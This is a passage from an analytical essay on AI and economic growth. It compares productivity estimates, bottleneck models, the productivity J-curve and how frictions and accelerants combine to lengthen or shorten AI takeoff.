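Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Output would rise somewhat more, because higher productivity encourages investment.

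Small changes to the inputs make a large difference to Acemoglu's estimate. Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* compares it with a Goldman Sachs projection about twenty times as large, an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade. Jones and Tonetti also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

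Korinek and colleagues apply the same method to newer data. By their measure, people used Anthropic's Claude substantially for about 14% of work tasks, but AI performed only about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, such as one contract review in ten. Based on trials and the experience of leading companies, they assume that AI lowers the labour cost of each instance it performs by 26% to 36%. With labour earning 60% of income, these inputs imply that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% by mid-2026, already more than a third of what Acemoglu expected for the decade.

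Progress in AI has changed the first input most. The 20% figure came from ratings of what language models could do around the time of GPT-4. For 2030, Korinek and colleagues use a range of 20% to 50%. The saving per task has changed less, since their lower figure is close to Acemoglu's 27%. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies a saving of about 80%, but Korinek and colleagues consider results from real workplaces a better guide.

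Only 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and even those used it for just some of their work. But Acemoglu's estimate multiplies three inputs, so doubling each of them would raise the ten-year gain from 0.7% to about 5.5%. Hulten's theorem is also less accurate for changes that large, and the calculation leaves out new products and faster research.

### Weak links

The weak-links argument covers research as well as production. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as a continuation of earlier automation. They found that growth could explode if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas, but that essential tasks hold growth back as long as they remain hard to improve. Automated goods get cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending, so further improvements in making them add less to total output.

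Computers are an example. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share fell because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if ρ is negative.

Jones and Tonetti base their value for ρ on studies of how easily capital can replace labour. The average elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3 in one review of these studies, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because companies can also replace labour by automating more tasks. Korinek and colleagues point out that some estimates of the elasticity between tasks, based on occupations, are above 1. In that case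 ρ would be positive, and the remaining human tasks would put no upper limit on output.

Jones and Tonetti use American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, replacing a worker with a machine brings no immediate gain, because a company switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They estimate that if companies had automated nothing new after 1950, about 87% of the productivity growth through 2023 would not have happened.

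For the future, they simulate two cases:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

Infinite income is a mathematical result, not a prediction, but it shows that weak links delay explosive growth in this model without preventing it. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last human tasks.

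In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey argues that the model is unlikely to change AI optimists' minds. Coey calls it a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation, but sees little in it that is specific to AI. Someone who expects AI to do most office work within a few years has no reason to accept a rate of automation based on the past, even the computer industry's past. The historical data are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated each year, which they call a "heroic measurement", and warn that their numbers may change.

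Research may be a bottleneck too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Davidson's model includes bottlenecks of this kind, as does a later model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), explosive growth is still possible in the later model if automation advances quickly enough.

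### An explosion in capabilities without double-digit growth

An economist can expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that growth will explode. Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will continue. But they consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast.

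They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in that time, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large, and a hundred times as large after another 15 years. Even their baseline is much faster than the roughly 2% annual growth that is normal in the United States.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion once capital can replace labour. They think the real economy would have to meet five further conditions, all at once:

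- AI automates work quickly in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on automated goods and services, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy too much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Jones suggests that cyberattacks are a particular worry because, if production depends on its weakest links, an attacker can do a lot of damage by breaking just one. Weak links could therefore slow AI's benefits while making its dangers arrive sooner.

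The condition about research seems too strong, at least for a short period of double-digit growth. GATE holds productivity outside AI constant and still produces explosive growth. The model by Korinek and colleagues, which Moll and Imas cite in support of their view, also reaches double digits with almost no help from faster research. It has three scenarios for the United States:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
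|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, so nearly all the growth comes from automation. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, and both include weak links. The much faster growth in this paper comes mainly from assuming that AI spreads much sooner.

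Moll and Imas note that growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario. That is weak evidence that such growth is unlikely, because Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. They also asked nearly 11,000 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the model on each complete set of answers. Median growth was 5.3%, but a quarter of the results were about 10% or higher. These results depend on the public's expectations, which may be wrong.

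Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who reviewed the scenarios also disagreed about them. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues accept that their estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

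These arguments mainly concern impact takeoff. In Moll and Imas's baseline, growth would barely reach 5% a year, the rate at which Davidson starts measuring impact takeoff. But their argument doesn't contradict his median estimate of 2.9 years for capability takeoff. Bottlenecks would lengthen that estimate only if they slowed AI research or chip production more than his model already allows for.

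### What the disagreement depends on

Potlogea and Ho argue that the strength of the bottleneck matters less than economists think. When they made bottlenecks in GATE much stronger than the default, growth usually still accelerated sharply. At the default strength, growth passes 30% a year once AI can do roughly 50–70% of tasks.

The bottleneck formula helps explain why growth in GATE can pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. With GATE's ρ, that much automation can raise output to at most about 2.5 times its starting level, which is enough for five years of growth at 20%. With Jones and Tonetti's ρ, the limit is about 1.7 times, enough for just under three years. A stronger bottleneck shortens the burst of growth but doesn't prevent it, and the economy has to keep automating to sustain that pace.

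Potlogea and Ho therefore give good reason to doubt that a negative ρ is enough to rule out explosive growth. Their simulations don't show that automation will be fast enough for such growth, though. In GATE, automation is fast partly because the planner invests enormous amounts in AI.

People who use similar models also disagree about when automation will come. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mostly because automation could come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. An economist who accepted that timing could keep weak links in the model and still forecast much faster growth.

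Physical capital is another source of disagreement. The table of output limits assumes that machines, buildings and energy supplies keep up with the work AI can do. If capital earns 40% of income and doesn't increase, an eightfold rise in labour's contribution multiplies output by only about 3.5 in a standard production function.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are more optimistic about growth despite this kind of limit, because companies can build AI workers but not people. More output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output. If the larger workforce also finds more ideas, doubling both workers and equipment can more than double output. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

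Over a few years, AI's effect on output depends heavily on how quickly capital can grow. Korinek and colleagues normally assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in the rent that capital earns. In the extreme scenario, this leaves output 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. The gain is 21% if capital rises by only 1% for each 1% increase in rent, and 43% if investors supply as much capital as anyone wants without a higher return. Companies can probably add computing capacity faster than most other capital, but factories, power plants and robots may take longer.

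Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different periods. Potlogea and Ho criticise extreme sceptics, such as those who see less than a 1% chance of growth above 30% by the end of the century. Moll and Imas say nothing about 2080 or 2100, and Jones and Tonetti's faster case leads to explosive growth around 2060. A forecast of several decades of moderate growth followed by a sudden acceleration would be consistent with all of them.

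Takeoff models usually predict that acceleration much sooner, so growth over the next few years can help test them. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Losing the bet would count strongly against their view, but winning would support it less strongly, because they could win even if growth passed 10%, which they consider extremely unlikely.

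## Intangible capital, reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Slow growth over the next few years wouldn't necessarily mean that AI has little effect, because firms might be spending heavily to prepare for it in ways that national statistics don't count. Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because they have uses throughout the economy, keep improving and lead people to invent other things that work with them. To benefit from one, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its staff, organise its data and develop new products, as well as buy the machines. This work creates intangible capital, which costs money to build and lasts for years but is mostly missing from measured investment.

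Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that measured productivity tends to dip when a new technology starts to spread, then rise later, tracing a J on a graph. They expect AI to follow this pattern if it turns out to be a general-purpose technology.

### What factories changed before electricity paid

Factories that ran on steam or water carried power to their machines through shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they often added them to this equipment. In this arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that powered several machines. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, had much greater advantages. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines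 arranged in the order that materials passed through them. Managers could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

Owners had good reason to wait, because their old plants still worked and replacing them early was unprofitable. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when power from regional utilities became much cheaper. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

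Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other, so the surge does not measure the effect of electricity alone.

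### Uncounted output and lost output

Measured productivity can dip because firms are producing something that statisticians don't count. It can also dip because reorganisation disrupts firms' work so that they produce less, and only this second cause slows takeoff.

An example illustrates the first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year, and it moves some of them to reorganising the business around AI. Each year that one worker spends reorganising creates an intangible asset worth one unit, which adds 0.1 units to output in every later year.

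| Year | Workers reorganising | Output sold | Output sold plus new assets | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 82 | 102 | 82 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 94 | 104 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

Measuring true productivity means counting the new assets as output when the firm builds them and as inputs when it uses them. In year 2, for example, the firm produces 102 units, including new assets, from 100 workers and two units' worth of input from the assets it built in year 1. Its true productivity never changes. Statisticians who count only sales and workers see productivity fall by a fifth because they leave out the assets the firm is building. Their estimate eventually ends up 5% too high because they also leave out the input from assets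 it has already built.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' equation gives the error in productivity growth for one type of equipment:

true growth − measured growth = (*λ*/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (investment growth − capital growth)

Here *z* is the price of a unit of equipment and *λ* is its value to the firm once it is installed and working. The first bracket is therefore the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of equipment. The second is equipment spending as a share of output, and the third is how much faster that spending grows than the stock of capital.

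Suppose firms make $2 of unmeasured intangible investment for every $1 they spend on equipment, equipment takes 3% of output, and equipment investment is growing 20 percentage points faster than the capital stock. Measured productivity growth is then too low by 2 × 0.03 × 0.2, or 1.2 percentage points a year. If equipment investment later grows 5 points more slowly than the stock, measured growth is 0.3 points too high. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still building intangible assets.

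The second cause, a real loss during adjustment, would show up even in perfect statistics. If the firm loses another 10 units a year to stoppages during the reorganisation, it gets no asset in return, and true productivity falls too. If the work takes six years instead of three, the full benefits arrive three years later.

The equation can't separate intangible assets from adjustment costs, because the gap between *λ* and *z* includes both. Investors may put a higher value on a firm that has already reorganised because its staff are well trained, or because its rivals still face the disruption.

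If official statistics understate growth early on and overstate it later, impact takeoff will still look later and more sudden than it is.

### Estimates for computers and software

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once intangible capital related to computer hardware and software is counted.

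They infer the value of intangible capital from share prices. In the 2018 draft, they compared the market values of listed American companies with the companies' recorded assets and past research spending. Each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with about two to three dollars of market value. They lacked similar company data for software and hardware, so they relied on an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. The draft's main calculations used $10. If the true figure is much lower, the correction should be much smaller too.

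The error also depends on whether investment is still speeding up. Research spending had grown steadily for decades, so the uncounted outputs and inputs nearly cancelled out. Software investment was still growing quickly, which made measured productivity growth too low. Hardware investment had slowed, which by 2016 made measured growth about 0.2 percentage points too high.

Intangible capital can be worth trillions of dollars, but hidden investment in it doesn't explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official figures put the slowdown at 1.23 percentage points a year. The draft's correction increased this to 1.68, because it added more to growth in the boom years before 2004 than afterwards.

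### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses, using surveys they had helped the US Census Bureau design. The surveys were conducted before companies began using chatbots widely, and covered technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), the same researchers report that even by the broadest measure, only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

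They combined the answers into an index of AI use. They then used three methods to estimate how productivity changes when the index rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much plants differ.

| Comparison | Data | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants with more and less AI | About 28,500 plants in 2021 | −1.33% |
| The same firms before and after adoption | About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
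| Plants with and without a reported lack of AI expertise | The 2021 plants | About −44% |

The last comparison is meant to isolate plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise. These plants made up about 3% of the sample and were less likely than average to be highly digitised. McElheran and colleagues therefore don't consider a 44% loss typical.

That estimate is also fragile. Plants that didn't report a lack of expertise scored only about 0.08 standard deviations higher on the AI index than plants that did, so the method multiplies the productivity difference between them by about 12. If something other than AI caused even a 1% difference in productivity, the estimate would shift by roughly 12 log points. In two groups of plants where expertise didn't predict AI use, it didn't predict productivity either, which is somewhat reassuring.

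The later recovery was modest. For each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017, firms had about 0.8% more employment growth over the next four years and 0.3% more growth in revenue per worker. These figures leave out firms that closed, which probably makes the results look better. The gain in revenue per worker is much smaller than the initial productivity loss of about 2%, although the two measures aren't quite the same. The study finds a dip followed by faster growth, but it doesn't show when the average firm comes out ahead.

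McElheran and colleagues argue that the dip reflects real disruption as well as mismeasurement. Lower profits alone wouldn't prove this, because firms record training and redesign as expenses even when that spending builds something useful. But adopting AI also led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old abandoned some well-established management practices, such as having frontline workers review performance figures. The researchers calculate that this could explain about half of the productivity loss at those plants. These results come from the same fragile method as the 44% estimate, so the type of disruption is more credible than its exact size.

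A loss at one plant can also overstate the loss to the firm. Plants became more productive when other plants in the same firm adopted AI, perhaps because knowledge spread between them.

### Productivity in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

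Either a weak effect of AI or the early part of a J-curve could produce that figure. If firms' uncounted work on AI grew by an amount equal to 1% of output over the year, the true increase in output per hour was about 3.1%. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had raised productivity by only about 0.3% in total by mid-2026, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the estimate is based on savings on tasks that people already do with AI and doesn't measure how much firms are spending to reorganise.

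Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more equipment, such as computers for data centres. The J-curve equation concerns total factor productivity, which accounts for measured capital. But the business cycle also affects total factor productivity, so changes over a year or two would still be hard to interpret.

Without independent evidence, the J-curve theory can explain almost any result, because its supporters can attribute low productivity to hidden investment and high productivity to the returns on it. Researchers could gather such evidence by surveying how much time staff spend on redesign and training, and by following the same firms for several years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest checking whether investment in a technology adds much more to firms' market value than it costs. For AI, that test has to allow for the possibility that investors are too optimistic.

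### Where reorganisation would enter the takeoff models

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE don't require firms to build up intangible capital before AI can contribute to output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' equations suggest how to add this requirement. In their model, a firm gives up more and more output the faster it invests, which helps explain why it can't instantly copy a successful competitor. GATE already includes this kind of cost for expanding computing capacity. A modeller could add a similar cost for reorganising firms and let AI raise output only as far as the firms' intangible capital allows.

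This would create a delay that depends on how valuable AI is. Suppose a reorganisation costs $10 million over five years, $20 million over two and a half years or $50 million over one year. If each year of waiting costs the firm $10 million in lost benefits, the cheapest choice is to finish in about 2.2 years. If better AI quadruples the cost of waiting to $40 million a year, the best time only halves, to about 1.1 years. Firms would adopt later systems faster than earlier ones, which can shorten impact takeoff.

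The need to reorganise probably slows AI companies only a little. Their researchers mostly work with software they can change themselves, and they don't have to rebuild a production line to try a new system. They do have to learn to check AI's work and choose among many more possible experiments. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, any initial dip in productivity there is already over. Adding reorganisation to the AI Futures Model would therefore probably change its results much less than adding it to GATE.

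Chip production also contributes to capability takeoff in Davidson's model, and the evidence from factories is more relevant there. But McElheran and colleagues estimated a smaller loss in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, and that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Letting AI or new firms do the work

AI might remove much of this delay by doing the reorganising itself. It can clean up data, prepare training for staff and write software to connect a company's systems. If AI instantly did four-fifths of a five-year reorganisation, and the rest took as long as before, the reorganisation would take one year.

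That would be a large improvement, but it depends on what the remaining fifth is. Staff still need time to learn, and managers may want to see the new process work before they stop using the old one. Factory owners in 1910 could have had perfect plans for electrification and still kept their old plants, because replacing them wasn't profitable. AI would have changed that only by making new plants cheaper or much more productive. At the older plants in the Census study, frontline workers held some of the useful knowledge, so an AI system would first have to learn it from them.

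New firms can avoid some of these problems by organising themselves around AI from the start. McElheran and colleagues' estimates for 2012–2017 imply that adopting AI raised productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it at older ones. One standard deviation more AI raised productivity by about 3% at a five-year-old firm and lowered it by about 2% at a 25-year-old firm. This is good evidence that the average dip is not inevitable. But the comparison includes only firms with data for both 2012 and 2017, so it leaves out the newest startups and those that had already failed.

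New firms also need time to grow. If they start with 1% of an industry's output and their share grows by half every year, they take almost ten years to reach 50%. If their share doubles every year, they take a little under six. Software companies might grow that fast, but a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients. Even in the 1920s, when a favourable investment climate made it worthwhile to build new, fully electrified plants, electricity's share of factory power took the whole decade to rise from about half to four-fifths.

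## Whether omitted frictions and omitted accelerants cancel

The models leave out some factors that would make takeoff longer, such as slow reorganisation, and others that would make it shorter, such as AI that speeds up chip production. These omissions could roughly cancel, leaving about three years as a fair central guess, but only by luck, because the effect of each factor depends on which others are acting at the same time and on how fast AI would otherwise be progressing.

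### Frictions that multiply, add or overlap

A model might predict a three-year takeoff but leave out three frictions, each of which would lengthen takeoff to 3.9 years on its own.

Frictions multiply when each one slows the same work in a different way. Suppose poor data means researchers need 1.3 times as many experiments, a chip shortage makes each experiment take 1.3 times as long, and security rules let the laboratory run for only ten months in every thirteen. A takeoff that would last three years without these frictions then lasts 3 × 1.3³, or about 6.6 years.

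Delays add up when each has to end before the next can begin. Suppose takeoff would last 3 years without delays, but a company has to wait 0.9 years for a power connection, then 0.9 years for a licence, then 0.9 years for staff to learn a new system. Takeoff then lasts 5.7 years. If the three waits all start on the same day, it lasts 3.9 years, the same as with one of them. Most real delays probably overlap in part.

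Adding an accelerant that doubles the speed of research halves the whole 6.6 years in the first case, but only the original three years in the other two, because faster research doesn't speed up licensing.

| How the frictions combine | Takeoff with three frictions | With the accelerant as well |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| They add | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| They run in parallel | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |

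One accelerant nearly cancels three frictions in the first row, falls well short of cancelling them in the second and more than cancels them in the third. Counting the factors on each side is therefore a poor guide to whether they cancel.

### Slow stretches take up most of the time

The examples so far assume that AI progresses at a steady pace. When the pace changes, it matters where along the way each factor acts. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calculates the time to reach a given capability by dividing the journey into tiny steps:

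total time = sum of (length of each step / speed during that step)

Slow steps contribute most to this sum. Suppose an effective FLOP gap spans four orders of magnitude, and AI crosses the first two at one per year and the last two at four per year. Takeoff then lasts 2.5 years, and the first half of the gap takes two of them.

| Change | First half | Second half | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
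| Early speed halved | 4 years | 0.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Late speed halved | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| Early speed halved, late speed doubled | 4 years | 0.25 years | 4.25 years |
| Early speed doubled, late speed halved | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |

In each of the last two rows, a friction and an accelerant of equal strength act on equal distances. They don't cancel in either row, and takeoff takes more than twice as long in one as in the other. An accelerant that acts only in the second half can save at most six months, even if it makes progress there instantaneous, while a friction in the first half can add any amount of delay.

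The omitted frictions could matter more than they seem to, because several of the omitted accelerants need very capable AI. AI can't greatly speed up chip production or medical research until it is good at them, and by then most of takeoff may be over. A sudden jump in ability also saves less time if it comes late. If each order of magnitude takes a year early in takeoff but three months later on, a late jump that skips one saves only three months.

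The argument assumes that AI progresses slowly at first and quickly later, which isn't true in every model. In Davidson's simple estimate without automation, the pace falls from about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.4. If it fell all at once, the first 1.9 orders of magnitude would take 2.7 years and the remaining 2.1 would take 5.3. A late accelerant would then save much more time than an early one. Late accelerants save little time only if AI is already greatly speeding up its own development.

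### What feedback adds

Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how one speed-up can lead to another when AI helps develop better AI. A friction inside this loop can also have knock-on effects.

Suppose the first order of magnitude takes a year and feedback makes each later one take half as long as the one before. The table compares three frictions that might affect this process.

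| Friction | Years for each order of magnitude | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 1.9 years |
| Every step takes 30% longer | 1.3, 0.65, 0.33, 0.16 | 2.4 years |
| Feedback is weaker: each step takes three-quarters as long as the last | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | 2.7 years |
| Every step needs three extra months | 1.25, 0.75, 0.5, 0.38 | 2.9 years |

The second friction has no effect on the first step but more than triples the length of the fourth. It also adds more time than an equally strong accelerant saves. The friction reduces the speedup per order of magnitude from 2 times to 1.33 times, which adds about 0.9 years. An accelerant that instead raised the speedup to 3 times would save about 0.4 years.

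The third friction matters more the longer the process continues. Over ten orders of magnitude, takeoff would last 2 years without it and 4.5 years with it. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go once around the loop, and shows that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The usual equations for an intelligence explosion leave out generation time.

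Many of those equations also leave out an accelerant, because they describe AI that matches human researchers and keeps getting cheaper to run but never gets more intelligent. Ord therefore considers them something of a lower bound on what might happen. More intelligent AI might make larger gains in each round of the loop and so need fewer rounds. If crossing the gap takes eight rounds of three months, takeoff lasts two years. Doubling the progress in each round shortens that to one year, but greater intelligence alone could not get it below three months, the length of one round.

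A rough research note from the research group Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines one friction of this type. It assumes that AI has automated AI research but developers still have to train each new model from scratch, which took about three months in 2025. Without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because developers use one doubling to make training twice as fast instead of making the model smarter, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, developers need two.

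A second calculation in the same note gives a much larger effect. It assumes that the first training run still lasts 100 days, although software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Retraining makes the explosion more than three times as long. The slowest of four cases goes from 8 months to 27, and the fastest from 1.3 months to 4.6. If the first training run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as without retraining.

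Forethought attributes the difference to whether developers have already shortened their training runs. They probably will have if AI takes over research gradually, so retraining will add little time, but they won't have if it takes over suddenly. Retraining can multiply the duration by anything from 1.2 to more than 3. Developers may also find ways around retraining, since better prompts and tools and more efficient ways to run a model don't require a new one.

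### GATE with three frictions added

Epoch AI has tested what happens when several frictions act on a takeoff model at once. Potlogea and Ho compared GATE's default simulation with one that had all three of the model's optional frictions switched on:

- Underinvestment in research. They set the "R&D wedge" to 10, which makes research spending less effective, because companies capture only part of the benefits of their discoveries.
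- Investor uncertainty. The planner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that AI can automate at most 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance that it can automate all of them.
- No reallocation of labour. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it never move to another.

The first friction barely changed the planner's initial investment in AI, so the second caused most of the fall from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three frictions, the economy still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century.

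Potlogea and Ho had expected the frictions to have a larger effect. They attribute the weak effect to the rapidly expanding AI workforce, which drives most of the growth in GATE and has a big impact even before AI can automate a very large share of tasks. The model's equations may also explain why each of these frictions is weak.

Research has steep diminishing returns in GATE. Hardware progress depends on spending raised to the power 0.14, so it would be just 28% slower if every dollar did only ten cents' worth of research. This wedge also applies only to research, so buying chips remains as worthwhile as before. Epoch AI calls this way of modelling underinvestment quite conservative, because it makes research less useful to society as well as less profitable.

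Investors who see only a 50% chance of automating all human work still have reason to spend enormous sums. Their uncertainty also ends before AI reaches 40% of tasks, because once AI passes 30%, the planner knows that full automation is possible. And *GATE* assumes that the true path always leads to full automation, so the experiment can show the effect of investors wrongly suspecting that AI will stall, but not the effect of an actual stall.

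Keeping workers in their old jobs is a more serious bottleneck, but it still allows growth. The formula for economic bottlenecks implies that automating 40% of tasks can multiply effective labour by at most 2.2 if nobody changes jobs, compared with 3.7 if everyone does. If capital kept up, a 2.2-fold increase would be enough for almost seven years of growth at 12% a year. The bottleneck disappears at full automation, when no tasks are left that only people can do.

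Since two of the three frictions vanish by the end and the third is weak, it isn't surprising that growth still passes 30% a year around full automation. This is good evidence that these frictions don't prevent explosive growth in GATE, but much weaker evidence about frictions that last, such as slow approval of medical treatments or a shortage of robots.

Potlogea and Ho didn't add the other frictions GATE omits, such as the slow spread of technology, or any of the omitted accelerants, so their experiment can't show whether the omissions cancel. They also compare growth at a given level of automation, not the time between two levels, so a friction that delayed every level by ten years could leave the growth figures almost unchanged.

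### The case for multiplying many obstacles

Some sceptics think three frictions are far too few. In 2023, Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten necessary events and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

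| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
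| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. This estimate concerns a date rather than takeoff duration, but it relies on the same idea that many separate obstacles combine into one very large one. The reasoning is sound if every step is necessary. Ten steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 35% of the time, which is easy to overlook when considering obstacles one by one.

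Sanders and Allyn-Feuer accepted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, but they thought their method was fair, partly because they had allowed for links between the steps. For example, their 46% chance of a massive expansion in chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. They would have put it far lower without that assumption.

Such links are hard to allow for fully. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. A forecaster who gives every step the average chance, 72.5%, and multiplies will conclude that all ten have a 4% chance of succeeding. The right answer is 30%, because the successes tend to come together. The forecaster could get this right by raising the probability after each success, to about 95% by the tenth step. But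 that means repeatedly imagining a world where progress is easier than the forecaster expects, and working out everything else that would be different in it.

Christiano raised a different objection, that not every step is necessary. He compared the method to adding up five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The total is above average half the time, but someone who requires all five to be above average will put the chance at 1 in 32. In AI development, better algorithms can make up for slower chips, and smarter AI can make up for worse robots. AI that automates research could help with many of the other steps at once.

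Sanders and Allyn-Feuer replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, not treated the steps as independent. Christiano answered that this didn't solve the problem. In his example, each of the five numbers still has a 50% chance of being above average given that the earlier ones were, so the answer is still 1 in 32. The mistake is requiring all five to be above average. His question about whether they thought a war would make advanced AI impossible was a weaker objection, since they had tried to count only disruptions severe enough to delay it beyond 2043.

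Another critic pointed out that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer had included events that could derail AI progress but none that could put it back on track. Such events might include an international race, very expensive superhuman AI that made key discoveries, or an economic boom that increased investment in the field. Giving each a 5% chance of success raises the overall estimate from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it to about 3%. These figures are as speculative as the originals, and success is less plausible if AI would otherwise miss the deadline by decades. But Sanders and Allyn-Feuer agreed that including such events would be reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

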